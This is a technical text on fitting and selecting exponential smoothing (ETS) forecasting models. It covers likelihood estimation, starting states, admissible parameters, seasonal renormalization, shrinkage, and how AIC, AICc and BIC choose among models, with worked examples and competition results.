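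The reply settles the formal question, but it doesn't make the single-error form a believable description of customers, because the model assumes that the permanent part of any month's jump is always α times the surprise. For forecasting, the case for one error is mainly practical. Ord, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Time Series Forecasting*, point out that its estimated states converge to the true ones as the series grows, and that it extends easily to nonlinear forms such as multiplicative Holt-Winters. In a nonlinear model with several errors, the observations don't determine the individual disturbances, so computing the likelihood means averaging over all their possible values, usually by simulation. That would be a heavy computational burden for a firm with 100,000 products to forecast on a short deadline.

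## Fitting the smoothing parameters and initial states

The label ETS(A,N,N) specifies a model's equations but not the values of its smoothing parameter α and starting level ℓ₀. A monthly model with a damped trend and seasonality has four parameters and thirteen free starting values, so the software must search what Gardner calls 17-dimensional space. The running example has so far used α = 0.3 and ℓ₀ = 100, neither of which was estimated.

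### Computing the likelihood

Most ETS software looks for the values that give the observed sales the highest likelihood. The search has five steps:

1. Guess the smoothing parameters and the starting states.
2. Run the recursion from the first month to the last and record each one-step error.
3. Compute the likelihood from the errors.
4. Adjust the guess in a direction that raises the likelihood.
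5. Return to step 2, and stop when no small adjustment helps.

In practice the software minimizes this function:

n log(Σεₜ²) + 2 Σ log|r(xₜ₋₁)|

Here n is the number of observations, the logarithms are natural, and r is the function that scales the error in the general form. The result is minus twice the log-likelihood, apart from a constant that depends only on n, so a lower value means a better fit.

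The first term measures the size of the errors. With normal errors, the likelihood is highest when σ² equals the average squared error, and substituting that value leaves n times the log of the sum of squared errors. In an additive-error model, r is 1 and its log is zero, so the second term vanishes and maximum likelihood gives the same estimates as least squares.

In a multiplicative-error model, r is the forecast, and the second term converts relative errors back into units. An error of 1% is 1 unit when the forecast is 100 and 4 units when it is 400. At 400 the same probability covers four times as many units, so the density is a quarter as high. In the running example, ETS(M,N,N) has a first term of −23.82 and a second term of 55.44, for a total of 31.62, compared with 31.64 for ETS(A,N,N). The multiplicative model would look far better on the first term alone, but only because its errors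 are fractions. The totals are nearly equal, so these six months contain almost no evidence about the error type.

Models with several error terms usually need a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks the hidden states and the uncertainty about them. ETS models have only one error term, so the parameters, the starting states and the data together determine every later state. One pass of the smoothing recursion is enough to compute these states, even for multiplicative Holt-Winters.

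### What six observations can settle

In the running example, raising α from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the sum of squared errors (SSE) from 195.2 to 171.0 and n log(SSE) from 31.64 to 30.85. But changing the starting level can reduce them just as much.

| α | Starting level | SSE | n log(SSE) | Forecast for month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 195.2 | 31.64 | 106.6 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 171.0 | 30.85 | 109.8 |
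| 0.3 | 103.5 | 171.4 | 30.86 | 107.0 |
| 0.51 | 101.9 | 167.1 | 30.71 | 109.1 |
| 0 | 105.2 | 152.8 | 30.18 | 105.2 |

The second and third rows fit almost equally well because the model can match the rise in sales over the six months with either a level that moves quickly or a higher initial level.

When α and the starting level are both free, the sum of squared errors has local minima at α = 0.51 and α = 0, shown in the last two rows. At α = 0, the level never moves, so the forecast is the average of all six months. This fits better than α = 0.51, but the sum of squared errors rises to about 172 between the two, so a search that only accepts lower errors can stop at 0.51 and miss the better fit.

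These six months of data can be used to rank two settings by fit, but not to determine α precisely. The drop from 31.64 to 30.85 means the likelihood is only about 1.5 times as high. By a common large-sample rule, any α for which the criterion is within about 3.8 of its minimum is compatible with the data. That range includes every α between 0 and 1, and even the naive forecast, at 32.63. The rule is rough for so short a series, but it is enough to show that if a program reports α = 0.51 for this product, the data don't justify that precision.

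### Setting the initial states

The simplest rules set the starting level to the first observation and the starting trend to the difference between the first two. In the example, this gives a level of 100 and a trend of 4 units a month, although sales rose by an average of only 2.4 a month over the whole period. One noisy month can distort these starting values. In a model without a trend, setting the level to the first observation also makes the first error zero, so that month contributes nothing to the estimate of α.

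Joint estimation searches for the starting states and the smoothing parameters together. Backcasting runs the recursion from the latest month to the earliest and uses the final states of that run as the starting states. In the example, a backward run that begins at 112 with α = 0.3 ends at a level of 104.1, close to the best-fitting starting level of 103.5 for this α.

Some developers of automatic ETS software have argued that joint estimation often gives substantially better forecasts than rules of thumb. Makridakis and Hibon found little sign of this in a 1991 experiment. According to Gardner, they fitted simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend to the 1,001 series of the first M competition, with starting values from least squares, backcasting and several simpler rules, including setting them all to zero. The choice of starting values hardly changed average accuracy on later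 data, and results were much the same for a second collection, made up of telecommunications series.

How long a starting value lasts helps reconcile the two positions. In simple smoothing with α = 0.3, less than a billionth of the starting level remains after five years of monthly data. The model updates each seasonal value only five times in that period, so with γ = 0.1 about 59% of the starting value remains. Makridakis and Hibon removed the seasonality before fitting, so they didn't test the starting values that last longest. Their result is good evidence that the choice rarely matters for non-seasonal series of reasonable length, but much weaker evidence for seasonal models or for products with two years of sales. They also cautioned that it might not hold for individual series.

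In some fitted models, the starting seasonal values determine almost the entire seasonal component. The textbook chapter *Estimation and model selection* fits ETS(M,A,M) to quarterly visitor nights in Australia from 2005 and gets γ = 0.0002. With γ this small, the seasonal factors barely change from their starting values, which put the first quarter 25% above the level and the second 23% below it.

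Joint estimation also has a weakness when the series is short, because it must estimate many parameters from few observations. In 2025 the R package smooth changed its default from joint estimation to backcasting. The developer explained in *smooth v4.3.0 in R* (R-bloggers, 2025) that the optimizer could not handle so many parameters. He expected the new default to be faster and "hopefully" more accurate.

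Backcasting can fail too, giving wildly wrong starting values for models such as monthly ETS(A,A,A) when γ is large, according to the release notes in CRAN's *smooth v4.5.2* (2026). The package now also offers a least-squares method. For given smoothing parameters, the errors of an additive model are a linear function of the starting states, so one least-squares calculation finds the best starting states and the search only has to adjust the smoothing parameters. Multiplicative models need several rounds of this calculation.

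### Limits on the parameters

Software traditionally keeps 0 < α < 1, 0 < β < α and 0 < γ < 1 − α, so that every update is a weighted average of old and new information. *Estimation and model selection* describes an R function that restricts the damping parameter φ to between 0.8 and 0.98 to prevent numerical difficulties.

A wider set of limits, the admissible region, requires only that the distant past stops affecting the forecast. In ETS(A,N,N), each observation has 1 − α times the weight of the one after it, so the weights shrink toward zero whenever α is between 0 and 2. With α = 1.5, the weights are 1.5, −0.75, 0.375 and so on, and the forecast overshoots the latest observation. With α = 2.2, the weights are 2.2, −2.64, 3.17 and keep growing in size. After two years of monthly data, an error of one unit in the starting level would change the forecast by about 80 units.

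For ETS(A,A,N), the admissible region is 0 < α < 2 and 0 < β < 4 − 2α. The traditional limits lie well inside it, as they do for all additive nonseasonal models, but this does not hold for all seasonal models. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007), in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, examined quarterly models with a damped trend and allowed γ to take any value up to 1. Some parameter sets within those limits gave forecasts that continued to depend on the distant past, mostly when γ was large. The stricter limit γ < 1 − α prevents this for quarterly data but not for monthly data. Gardner reports that Archibald found parameters near the boundaries that passed the standard test but still gave some older observations more weight than recent ones. Gardner advises distrusting values near a boundary in any seasonal model.

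The admissible region also affects how well a model can follow a changing season. Hyndman and colleagues compared additive Holt-Winters with a model that has a separate error for each component, which gives it a much smaller admissible region when the season changes quickly. They fitted both to eight series with changing seasonal patterns and withheld the last four years. Holt-Winters had the lower root mean squared error (RMSE) on all eight. The gap was large for Turkish building permits, 0.25 against 1.81 on a log scale, and small for Australian ones, 0.95 against 0.99. Holt-Winters might not have the same advantage on series with a steady season.

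### The constraint on seasonal values

If we add 5 units to the level of an additive seasonal model and subtract 5 from all twelve seasonal values, every forecast stays the same, so we cannot tell from any amount of data which version is right. Fixing the sum of the starting seasonal values removes this ambiguity, so the twelve monthly values count as only eleven free parameters.

Renormalizing restores the required sum of the seasonal values after later updates. If December's error is 12 units and γ is 0.1, December's seasonal value rises by 1.2 and the average of all twelve rises by 0.1. The correction subtracts 0.1 from each seasonal value and adds 0.1 to the level, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. In a multiplicative model whose factors have drifted to an average of 1.02, renormalizing divides every factor by 1.02 and multiplies the level and the trend by 1.02.

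Renormalizing the seasonal values without adjusting the level is a mistake, and Gardner describes it as very common in practice. Lawton showed that, in the additive method, it biases the forecasts until the level adjusts, unless the program renormalizes the seasonal values every period. Planners need renormalized values both to compare the seasonal patterns of two products and to report the level.

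### When the search fails

The running example has two low points with only two unknowns, and a seasonal model can have many more. Gardner recommends starting the search from several different points and comparing the results. This multiplies the computing time, so automatic systems often use only one well-chosen starting point.

An estimate at a boundary may be valid or may reflect a failed fit. A γ near zero often means that the seasonal pattern is stable, and an α near 1 often means that the naive forecast is hard to improve on. Other boundary estimates result from software errors. In the smooth package, a function for a more general single-error model applied the limits 0 and 1 to the starting states as well as to the smoothing parameters. On a series with values around 100, the estimated starting states stuck near 1, and the sum of squared errors was 9,732, compared with 368 with backcasting,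 according to CRAN. After the error was fixed in September 2026, the two methods agreed to within a few tenths of a percent.

That error was easy to see by comparing two fits. A firm with 50,000 products won't inspect every fit, but it can automatically check for ones that are worse than they should be. The naive forecast is ETS(A,N,N) with α = 1, so if the fitted ETS(A,N,N) model has a much larger sum of squared errors than the naive forecast, the parameter search has failed.

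Two correct programs can also give different answers for the same series and the same ETS label. They may set the starting states differently, limit φ to different ranges, or stop the search at different points. Two packages did disagree in a 2026 simulation. When the function is as flat as in the running example, a small difference in procedure can change α a lot. The forecasts usually change less, so they are a better basis than the parameters for comparing programs.

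### Other loss functions

Squared errors give large misses a lot of influence. In the example with α = 0.3, month 4 accounts for 49% of the sum of squared errors but only 34% of the sum of absolute errors. Gardner therefore favours absolute errors for series with outliers, but advises trying both because there are exceptions. Makridakis and Hibon also compared loss functions in their 1991 study, including absolute, percentage and asymmetric ones, and again found little difference on average.

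A planner who orders twelve months ahead could instead choose the parameters that minimize errors twelve months ahead. For ETS(A,N,N), the error variance h months ahead is σ²(1 + (h − 1)α²), where σ² is the one-step variance. At twelve months, this is 1.99σ² for α = 0.3 and 1.11σ² for α = 0.1, so the smaller α gives a lower variance unless its one-step variance is at least 79% higher. Svetunkov and Kourentzes conclude in *Model parameter estimation with trace forecast likelihood* that such loss functions pull the smoothing parameters towards zero, and more strongly at longer horizons. This helps when the model has a component the product doesn't need, but it makes α too small when the model is right. Kourentzes reports both accuracy and economic gains on retail sales.

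Shrinkage pulls the parameters towards zero directly. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes, in *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, minimize a loss such as

(1 − λ) × (mean squared error) + λ(α² + β² + γ² + (1 − φ)²)

and choose λ by testing forecasts on withheld observations. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ = 1 the states never change. For one series with 30 observations, shrinkage lowered α from 0.47 to 0.19. The RMSE fell only from 5.57 to 5.49, but the average bias fell from 1.14 to 0.74.

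In their simulations with 28 observations, four versions of the method cut the RMSE of forecasts one to seven days ahead by 2 to 8% compared with maximum likelihood. The gains were smaller with 420 observations. On 86 monthly series of emergency admissions at a hospital in northeast England, the RMSE fell by 9 to 10% one month ahead and by 3 to 6% over twelve months. Bias got slightly worse at one month and improved over twelve.

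The hospital gains were no smaller with 108 months of data than with 36, so a short history can't be the whole explanation. Smaller parameters may also protect against a model that has the wrong form. However, all 86 series came from one hospital, and a product whose demand shifts quickly needs a large α. Shrinkage also means the parameters no longer maximize the likelihood, as the usual information criteria require. Pritularga and colleagues therefore chose each series' model with the AICc and then refitted it with shrinkage.

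## Scoring the fitted models with AIC, AICc and BIC

Fitting gives each candidate form its own parameters, starting states and likelihood, and the software then has to keep one form per product. Among additive-error models, choosing the form with the highest likelihood means choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, which nearly always has the most parameters.

### Why the closest fit is the wrong choice

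Suppose a product's sales vary at random around a constant level, with variance σ². A forecaster with 24 months of data could fit one constant level or twelve separate monthly averages. Each monthly average comes from only two observations, so it follows their noise. On average, the sum of squared errors is 23σ² for the constant level and 12σ² for the monthly averages. Although the monthly averages fit the past data more closely, their forecasts for the following year are worse, with a mean squared error of 1.5σ² against 1.04σ² for the constant level.

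Fitting a model to data makes it look better on those data than it is. Testing on withheld months avoids this problem, but Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these months often provide too few errors for a reliable choice, and that penalizing the in-sample fit usually works better. The penalty should match the amount by which the in-sample fit overstates the model's performance.

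### What the AIC estimates

Hirotugu Akaike worked out that amount in the early 1970s. His criterion is

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

where L is the maximized likelihood and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data. The lowest score wins.

The AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same process, as measured by the expected log-likelihood, which is the average log density the model assigns to such data. Kitagawa and Higuchi put this in terms of Kullback-Leibler information, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. This information equals a term that depends only on the true process, minus the expected log-likelihood. That first term is the same for every candidate, so a forecaster can rank the models without knowing the true process.

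SAS's *Time Series Analysis and Examples* notes that the average log-likelihood of the observed data is a fair estimate of the expected log-likelihood when the parameter values are fixed in advance. The estimate is too high when the software has chosen the parameters to maximize it on the same data.

Comparing two samples shows the size of this bias. Pollock, in *The AIC Criterion*, takes two independent samples of equal length from one process and compares their likelihoods at the same parameter values. With normal errors and a known variance, the two values of −2 log L differ by the difference between the sums of squares, divided by σ². In the earlier example of a constant level estimated from 24 months, the sum of squares around the true level, divided by σ², averages 24 in either sample. Around the estimated level, it averages 23 in the sample used for fitting, because the estimate moved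 towards that sample's noise, and 25 in the new sample, because the estimate is slightly wrong. The average gap is therefore 2 for one estimated quantity. In large samples each further quantity adds another 2, so the gap for k quantities is 2k.

This argument requires maximum likelihood estimates, a model that is at least a good approximation to the process, and many observations per estimated quantity. It also assumes that the future behaves like the past. It doesn't require the errors to be normal or one candidate to be a special case of another.

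For additive normal errors, the AIC has a direct link to forecast errors. Hyndman (2023), in *AIC calculations*, derives the formula for a regression, and the same algebra applies to an additive-error ETS model:

AIC = n log(MSE) + 2k + C

Here MSE is the mean squared one-step error on the fitting data, and the constant C = n + n log(2π) depends only on the number of observations. Ranking models by AIC is the same as ranking them by MSE × exp(2k/n). With 60 months of data, the multiplier is 1.11 for a model with k = 3 and 1.65 for one with k = 15. Using the AIC therefore amounts to assuming that the second model's in-sample error is about 40% too low.

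*Facts and fallacies of the AIC* (2013), a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, gives the general result that, with enough data, the model with the lowest AIC also has the lowest mean squared error for one-step forecasts of new observations. This result does not directly cover errors twelve months ahead. It also applies only to squared errors, so the selected model may do less well on absolute or percentage errors.

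### AICc and BIC

The AIC penalty is too small when k is large relative to n. The variance is one reason. A model with many parameters leaves small errors in the fitting data, so its estimate of σ² is too low, and new observations then fall much further from the forecast than the model allows for. The corrected criterion is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The textbook appendix *AIC and Cross Entropy* gives the full AICc penalty as 2kn/(n − k − 1). For k = 3 and n = 120, this is 6.2, compared with 6 for AIC, so the correction hardly matters. The penalty grows without limit as k approaches n − 1. The formula is exact for linear regression with normal errors but approximate for ETS.

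*Estimation and model selection* omits the 2 from the numerator of the AICc correction, but the software output on the same page uses the correct version. The model for Australian visitor nights has k = 9 and 44 quarters of data, so the correction is 180/34 = 5.3, which is consistent with the printed AIC of 225 and AICc of 230.

The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, answers a different question:

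BIC = −2 log L + k log n

The BIC approximates −2 times the log of the data's average probability under a model, where the average is taken over the parameter values that seemed plausible before seeing the data. If all candidates are initially equally credible, the model with the lowest BIC is roughly the most probable one given the data. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that it has the lowest BIC approaches 1 as the series gets longer.

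The AIC, unlike the BIC, is not consistent, so it can select a model with unnecessary parameters however long the series. In about 16% of large samples, adding one unnecessary parameter of the ordinary kind lowers −2 log L by more than 2, the AIC's penalty. With 60 observations, the BIC's penalty is 4.1 per parameter, and the reduction exceeds it in only 4% of samples. Whether this counts against the AIC depends on whether there is a true model to find. Hyndman is not concerned, writing in Hyndsight that "I don't believe there is a true model to be selected". That seems right for sales forecasting, since ETS equations don't generate real sales. Models chosen by the BIC may still forecast better in some cases, but because they are smaller, not because the BIC is consistent.

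In the running example of six months, a straight line, which is ETS(A,A,N) with α and β at zero, has a sum of squared errors (SSE) of 59.1, compared with 152.8 for the best ETS(A,N,N) model. The AIC, calculated here as n log(SSE) + 2k, favours the trend, at 34.5 with it (k = 5) and 36.2 without it (k = 3). The BIC favours the trend by slightly more, because its penalty per parameter is log 6, which is less than the AIC's 2. But the AICc is undefined for the trend model, since n − k − 1 is zero. With a seventh month of sales, the AICc would add a correction of 60 to the AIC for the trend model and 8 for the other, which practically rules out the trend.

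### Counting the estimated quantities

The parameter count k includes the smoothing parameters, the damping parameter if there is one, the free starting states and the error variance. The seasonal starting values have a fixed sum, so a monthly pattern adds eleven free states and a quarterly pattern adds three.

| Model | Parameters | Free starting states, monthly | k, monthly | k, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
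| ETS(A,N,N) | α | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ETS(A,A,N) | α, β | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| ETS(A,A_d,N) | α, β, φ | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| ETS(A,N,A) | α, γ | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| ETS(A,A,A) | α, β, γ | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| ETS(A,A_d,A) | α, β, γ, φ | 13 | 18 | 10 |

Changing any component from additive (A) to multiplicative (M) does not change the number of estimated quantities. A trend adds two, and seasonality adds 12 for monthly data or 52 for weekly data with a yearly pattern.

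Sources differ on whether k, the number of parameters, includes the variance. Hyndman and Khandakar leave it out, while *Estimation and model selection* includes it. The choice doesn't change the differences between models' AIC or BIC scores, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. It does change the differences in AICc, because the AICc penalty rises more than proportionally with k. With 24 observations, the AICc penalty for ETS(A,N,A) is 82.8 points larger than for ETS(A,N,N) if k includes the variance, and 70.1 points larger if it doesn't.

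### Whether starting states belong in the penalty

Most of the parameters counted for a seasonal model are starting states. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, examined arguments for and against including these states in the penalty and called the question a puzzle.

The derivation of AIC's 2k penalty supports counting the starting states in k. If the software estimates them by maximizing the likelihood, they fit some of the noise in the data, as any other estimated parameter does. The twelve monthly averages at the start of this section show how large this effect can be.

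One argument against counting the starting states as parameters is that they are random. A product usually had sales before its first recorded month, so its level in that month was the result of earlier random errors. *Linear Innovations State Space Models with Random Seed States*, a chapter in the 2008 book by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, treats the starting states as random for this reason. Under this treatment, the forecaster averages over the possible values of the starting states instead of estimating them, so they do not count as parameters.

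The derivation of 2k assumes that each estimate becomes more accurate as the series grows. In simple smoothing with α = 0.3, the starting level's effect on the forecast shrinks by 30% a month, so even an endless series contains only as much information about that level as two direct observations. Once the effect has faded, an error in the starting level does not harm future forecasts. In the two-sample calculation, one point of the penalty came from fitting the old noise and the other from being wrong about new data. Only the first applies to a starting level whose effect has faded, which suggests a penalty of about 1, halfway between the two practices.

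The case for a full penalty is much stronger for seasonal starting values. When γ is near zero, as it often is, their influence barely fades and each new year of data adds information about them, so they behave like ordinary parameters. With monthly data, they make up eleven of the twelve additional quantities estimated in ETS(A,N,A) compared with ETS(A,N,N), so leaving them out of the parameter count would remove nearly all of the penalty for adding seasonality.

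The way software counts estimated quantities has changed, sometimes without users noticing. R-bloggers' *The first draft of “Forecasting and Analytics with ADAM”* (2022) used the R function adam() to fit ETS(M,A,M) to 132 months of airline passenger numbers. The function counted 17 estimated quantities and gave an AIC of 968.6 and an AICc of 974.0. Svetunkov (2026), in *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, used the same function, model form and months, but with backcast starting states, which the function doesn't count. It reported four estimated quantities, an AIC of 958.4 and an AICc of 958.7. The scores improved although the fit got worse, with −2 log L rising by 15.8. With all 17 quantities counted, the second AIC would have been 984.4. Backcast states don't maximize the likelihood, so a full penalty may be too much, but they come from the same data, so no penalty is surely too little for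 a seasonal model.

### Two years of monthly data

The clearest effect of these penalties is on products with short histories. Suppose a product has 24 monthly observations, and the software compares ETS(A,N,N), with k = 3, to ETS(A,N,A), with k = 15. The AICc penalties are

2 × 3 × 24/20 = 7.2 and 2 × 15 × 24/8 = 90

To have the lower AICc, the seasonal model must therefore reduce n log(SSE) by more than 82.8. With n = 24, its sum of squared errors must be smaller than the other model's by a factor of more than exp(82.8/24), or about 31.5, which means removing about 97% of the squared error. The required factor is only 2.7 under AIC, where the penalties differ by 24 points, and 4.9 under BIC, where they differ by 38.1.

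The next table shows the same calculation for longer histories. Each entry is the factor by which the seasonal model must reduce the sum of squared errors.

| History | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.7 | 31.5 | 4.9 |
| 36 months | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 48 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 60 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 120 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With two years of data, the AICc is by far the strictest criterion, but from four years on it is more lenient than the BIC. If k leaves out the variance, the AICc's factor at two years falls to 18.6, which most products still don't reach. With two years of quarterly data, the AICc of ETS(A,N,A) is undefined because n − k − 1 = 0.

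A simple case shows how strong a seasonal pattern must be for the criteria to favor a seasonal model. The monthly pattern is fixed, the noise around it is independent with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the smoothing parameters of both models are zero. The average results are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the monthly pattern needed | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| For the seasonal model to forecast better | 6.8 | 4.8 |
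| For a lower AIC | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| For a lower BIC | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| For a lower AICc | 38.5 | 8.3 |

With two years of monthly data, the AICc rejects seasonal patterns with standard deviations from about 7 to 38 units, even though including them would improve the forecasts. This happens because the AICc scores the whole forecast distribution. Fitting twelve monthly averages to 24 observations gives an estimated variance of about half the true noise variance. The actual forecast errors have 1.5 times the noise variance, or about three times the model's estimate. The AICc penalty accounts for this underestimate, which doesn't matter to a planner who only wants a point forecast.

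This is why automatic ETS rarely picks a seasonal form from two years of data, and a 2026 simulation found the same. Switching to the plain AIC makes false seasonality more likely. In the same simplified case, if the data were pure noise, selecting by AIC would give a seasonal model to about 15% of products, compared with 1% for the BIC and practically none for the AICc. A planner who knows that a product such as sunscreen is seasonal can do better by fixing the seasonal component, the third letter of the label, and letting the software choose the other two.

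These thresholds apply to software that counts the starting states as estimated quantities. When software leaves them out of the count, as adam() does with backcasting, the two models differ by one estimated quantity, and the AICc threshold at 24 months is a factor of only 1.12. One package could therefore select a seasonal model for a two-year-old product while another selects a non-seasonal one, even though both use AICc.

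With a long history, the penalty for adding seasonality has little effect on the choice of model. A user of the RStudio Community forum asked why a seasonal model had the lower AIC for monthly pig numbers from the Australian state of Victoria. The user saw no seasonality in a plot of the autocorrelations, yet the AIC was 13,545 for ETS(A,N,A) and 13,737 for ETS(A,N,N). The gap between the printed BIC and AIC implies 558 months of data. For a series that long, the seasonal model needs to reduce the squared error by only 4% to have the lower AIC. The scores imply a reduction of 32%, so the data were seasonal even if the plot didn't show it.

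### Choosing the error type

The likelihood can distinguish an additive-error model from its multiplicative counterpart even when their point forecasts are identical and therefore equally accurate, because it also depends on the width of each model's distribution around each forecast.

Suppose the forecast is 100 in each of the first twelve months and 400 in each of the next twelve, and every error is 5% of the forecast, so 5 units in the first year and 20 in the second. The additive model has one standard deviation for all 24 months, about 14.6 units, which is too large for the first year and too small for the second. The multiplicative model has a standard deviation of 5% of the forecast throughout, which fits both years.

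The fitting criterion n log(Σεₜ²) + 2 Σ log|r(xₜ₋₁)| is 204.9 for the additive model and 186.8 for the multiplicative model, where the first term contributes −67.5 and the second 254.3. The difference of 18.1 means the data are about 8,500 times as likely under the multiplicative model. If the errors had instead been 5 units in both years, the criterion would have favoured the additive model by the same 18.1. Both models have the same k, so ranking them by AIC, AICc or BIC gives the same result.

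When sales hardly change, the scores barely distinguish multiplicative from additive errors. If the second year's forecasts are 110 instead of 400, still with 5% errors, the multiplicative model scores only 0.1 better. The first letter of the selected label, which gives the error type, is then almost random.

### Scores that cannot be compared

An information criterion can rank models only when their likelihoods are computed from the same observations in the same units. A model fitted to the last 36 months has a different score from one fitted to all 60, mainly because its likelihood covers fewer observations. Hyndsight therefore calls it meaningless to compare AIC values across data sets. An AIC of 200 for one product and 900 for another doesn't show which is easier to forecast.

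The units of the data affect −2 log L because the likelihood is a density. If a planner records 24 months of sales in dozens instead of single units, −2 log L falls by 119 points but the forecasts don't change. Taking logarithms has a similar effect. To compare a model of log sales with a model of sales, the forecaster must add 2 Σ log yₜ (about 221 points for 24 months of sales near 100) to the first model's −2 log L. The problem doesn't arise within a single run of R's ets() function, because the function applies any requested transformation first and then compares only additive models of the transformed series.

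ETS and ARIMA scores are not comparable. Differencing removes observations from an ARIMA model's likelihood, and the two families treat starting values differently. According to Hyndsight, even ETS(A,N,N) and its exact equivalent ARIMA(0,1,1) have different AIC values.

Comparing AICc between ETS and ARIMA models can be misleading, as the quarterly cement series shows. OTexts reports an AICc of −107.3 for the selected ARIMA model and −0.6 for ETS(M,N,M), but the ETS model had the lower root mean squared error on the withheld quarters after 2007, 0.184 against 0.200. The gap in AICc arises largely because ets() leaves out of the likelihood a constant that the ARIMA function includes. For 80 quarters, restoring the constant would lower the ETS model's AICc by 123.5 points to about −124, below ARIMA's. Even that wouldn't prove the ETS model better, because the ARIMA likelihood covers only the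 76 quarters left after seasonal differencing. A forecaster choosing between the two families needs to compare their errors on withheld data.

The same constant can make scores hard to compare even within one model family. Hyndman fitted the same regression to 100 observations with two R functions and got AICs of 275.6 and −8.2. Scores from different programs, or from one program with different rules for starting states, shouldn't be ranked together.

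Finally, a score means little if the software didn't estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. Minimizing squared errors meets this condition when the errors are additive and normal, but minimizing percentage errors does not. When Svetunkov fits a model by minimizing cubed absolute errors, adam() prints that information criteria are unavailable.

### The automatic algorithm

Hyndman and colleagues proposed an automatic selection procedure along with their state-space framework, and Hyndman and Khandakar put it into the R package forecast. Spelled out with the current defaults of its ets() function, it runs as follows for each series:

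1. Check the data. If any value is zero or negative, keep only the six fully additive models. If the series has no seasonal period, drop all seasonal models.
2. Drop the numerically unstable forms and those with a multiplicative trend. This leaves fifteen candidates for a positive seasonal series and six for a positive non-seasonal one.
3. Fit every remaining candidate by maximum likelihood, estimating the smoothing parameters and the starting states together.
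4. Calculate the AICc of each fitted model and keep the lowest. The 2008 description used the AIC, and users can still ask for it or for the BIC.
5. Run the chosen model's equations forward with future errors set to zero, which gives the point forecasts.
6. Calculate prediction intervals from a formula where one exists, and otherwise by simulating many possible futures.

The exclusions in step 2 are a precaution as well as a way to save time. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the eleven unstable forms can have infinite forecast variance at long horizons, which would make any prediction interval useless. The user can turn the exclusions off, or fix any letter of the label and let the function select the rest.

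A firm that fits fifteen candidate models to each of 100,000 seasonal products has to run 1.5 million fits in every forecasting round. The adam() function reduces the number with a branch-and-bound search, which fits a few models first and uses their scores to decide which components to consider further. It selects by AICc by default, according to *ADAM is Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*. On the airline series, it started with ETS(A,N,N), ETS(A,N,A), ETS(M,N,M) and ETS(M,A,M), and its progress report implies seven fits in all. However, the search can skip the model that would have had the lowest score.

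## Whether selection by AIC improves forecasts

Automatic selection can take fifteen fits per product when each series gets its own form (individual selection). A firm could skip most of these fits by giving every product the same form (aggregate selection). The extra fitting is worthwhile only if the individually selected models forecast better than one sensible form would. When Hyndman and colleagues introduced selection by AIC in 2002, their forecasts compared well with those from commercial software and a rule-based expert system, but they did not test them against a single form used for every series, such as the obvious choice of a damped trend.

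### One damped trend for every series

Gardner used published results to make the missing comparison between the damped trend and the models with the lowest AIC. Each cell of the table gives the damped trend's error first, then the error of the lowest-AIC models. The first row gives mean absolute percentage errors from the original M competition, and the other rows give sMAPEs from the M3 competition of 2000.

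| Series | One period ahead | Six periods ahead | Longest horizon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 1,001 series | 8.3 / 9.0 | 17.9 / 19.3 | 21.7 / 29.0 | 16.2 / 17.6 |
| M3, 645 annual | 8.0 / 9.3 | 24.0 / 25.8 | 24.0 / 25.8 | 17.2 / 18.5 |
| M3, 756 quarterly | 5.1 / 5.0 | 11.3 / 12.1 | 12.8 / 14.2 | 9.3 / 9.9 |
| M3, 1,428 monthly | 11.9 / 11.5 | 12.6 / 12.3 | 18.9 / 18.9 | 14.6 / 14.5 |

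Selection by AIC was more accurate only at short horizons in the quarterly and monthly M3 data, and by at most 0.8 points. On the 1,001 series, it was less accurate by more than seven points at a horizon of 18 periods.

The two sets of results differ in more than the use of the AIC, though. The 2002 models began damping a step later, so they add about 11% more trend at every horizon when φ = 0.9, although different fitted parameters can offset this. Their 24 candidates also included growth by a constant percentage, which R's ets() function now leaves out by default. Hyndman and colleagues used the plain AIC, whereas ets() now defaults to the AICc. With 20 annual observations, a damped trend has to lower −2 log L by 6 points relative to simple smoothing to be selected under the AIC, but by 11 under the AICc, so today's default would select a trend for fewer short series.

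Some of the differences favoured selection. *The Simulacrum* (Montero-Manso and Scharth, 2026) reprints the 2002 results for the 1,001 series, separated by fitting rule. The 17.6% in Gardner's table matches the result from the best of the five rules, the one that minimized errors one to three steps ahead. With maximum likelihood, the basis of the AIC, the error was 18.55%. However, the damped trend's 16.2% comes from the method's own inventors, so M3 is the fairer test. In M3 the damped trend ran on seasonally adjusted data while the ETS models estimated the seasonal pattern themselves, but that can't explain the gap in the annual series, which have no seasonal pattern.

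In these collections, choosing among models with the 2002 procedure did not improve forecasts on average, though the comparison doesn't show that the AIC is a bad criterion.

One reason may be that a damped trend already adapts to each series. The software still estimates φ every time, so the forecast can range from a nearly linear trend to a nearly flat line. Gardner suggests this as an explanation of the method's robustness, since fitting the parameters partly replaces choosing between forms.

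Selecting a model by AIC can make forecasts less accurate even when the best model is among the candidates. In a 2001 simulation that Gardner cites, Hyndman generated series for which simple smoothing is the best possible method. He used the AIC to choose among a few ARIMA models, one of them equivalent to simple smoothing. The resulting squared errors were significantly larger than those of simple smoothing because the AIC sometimes selected another model.

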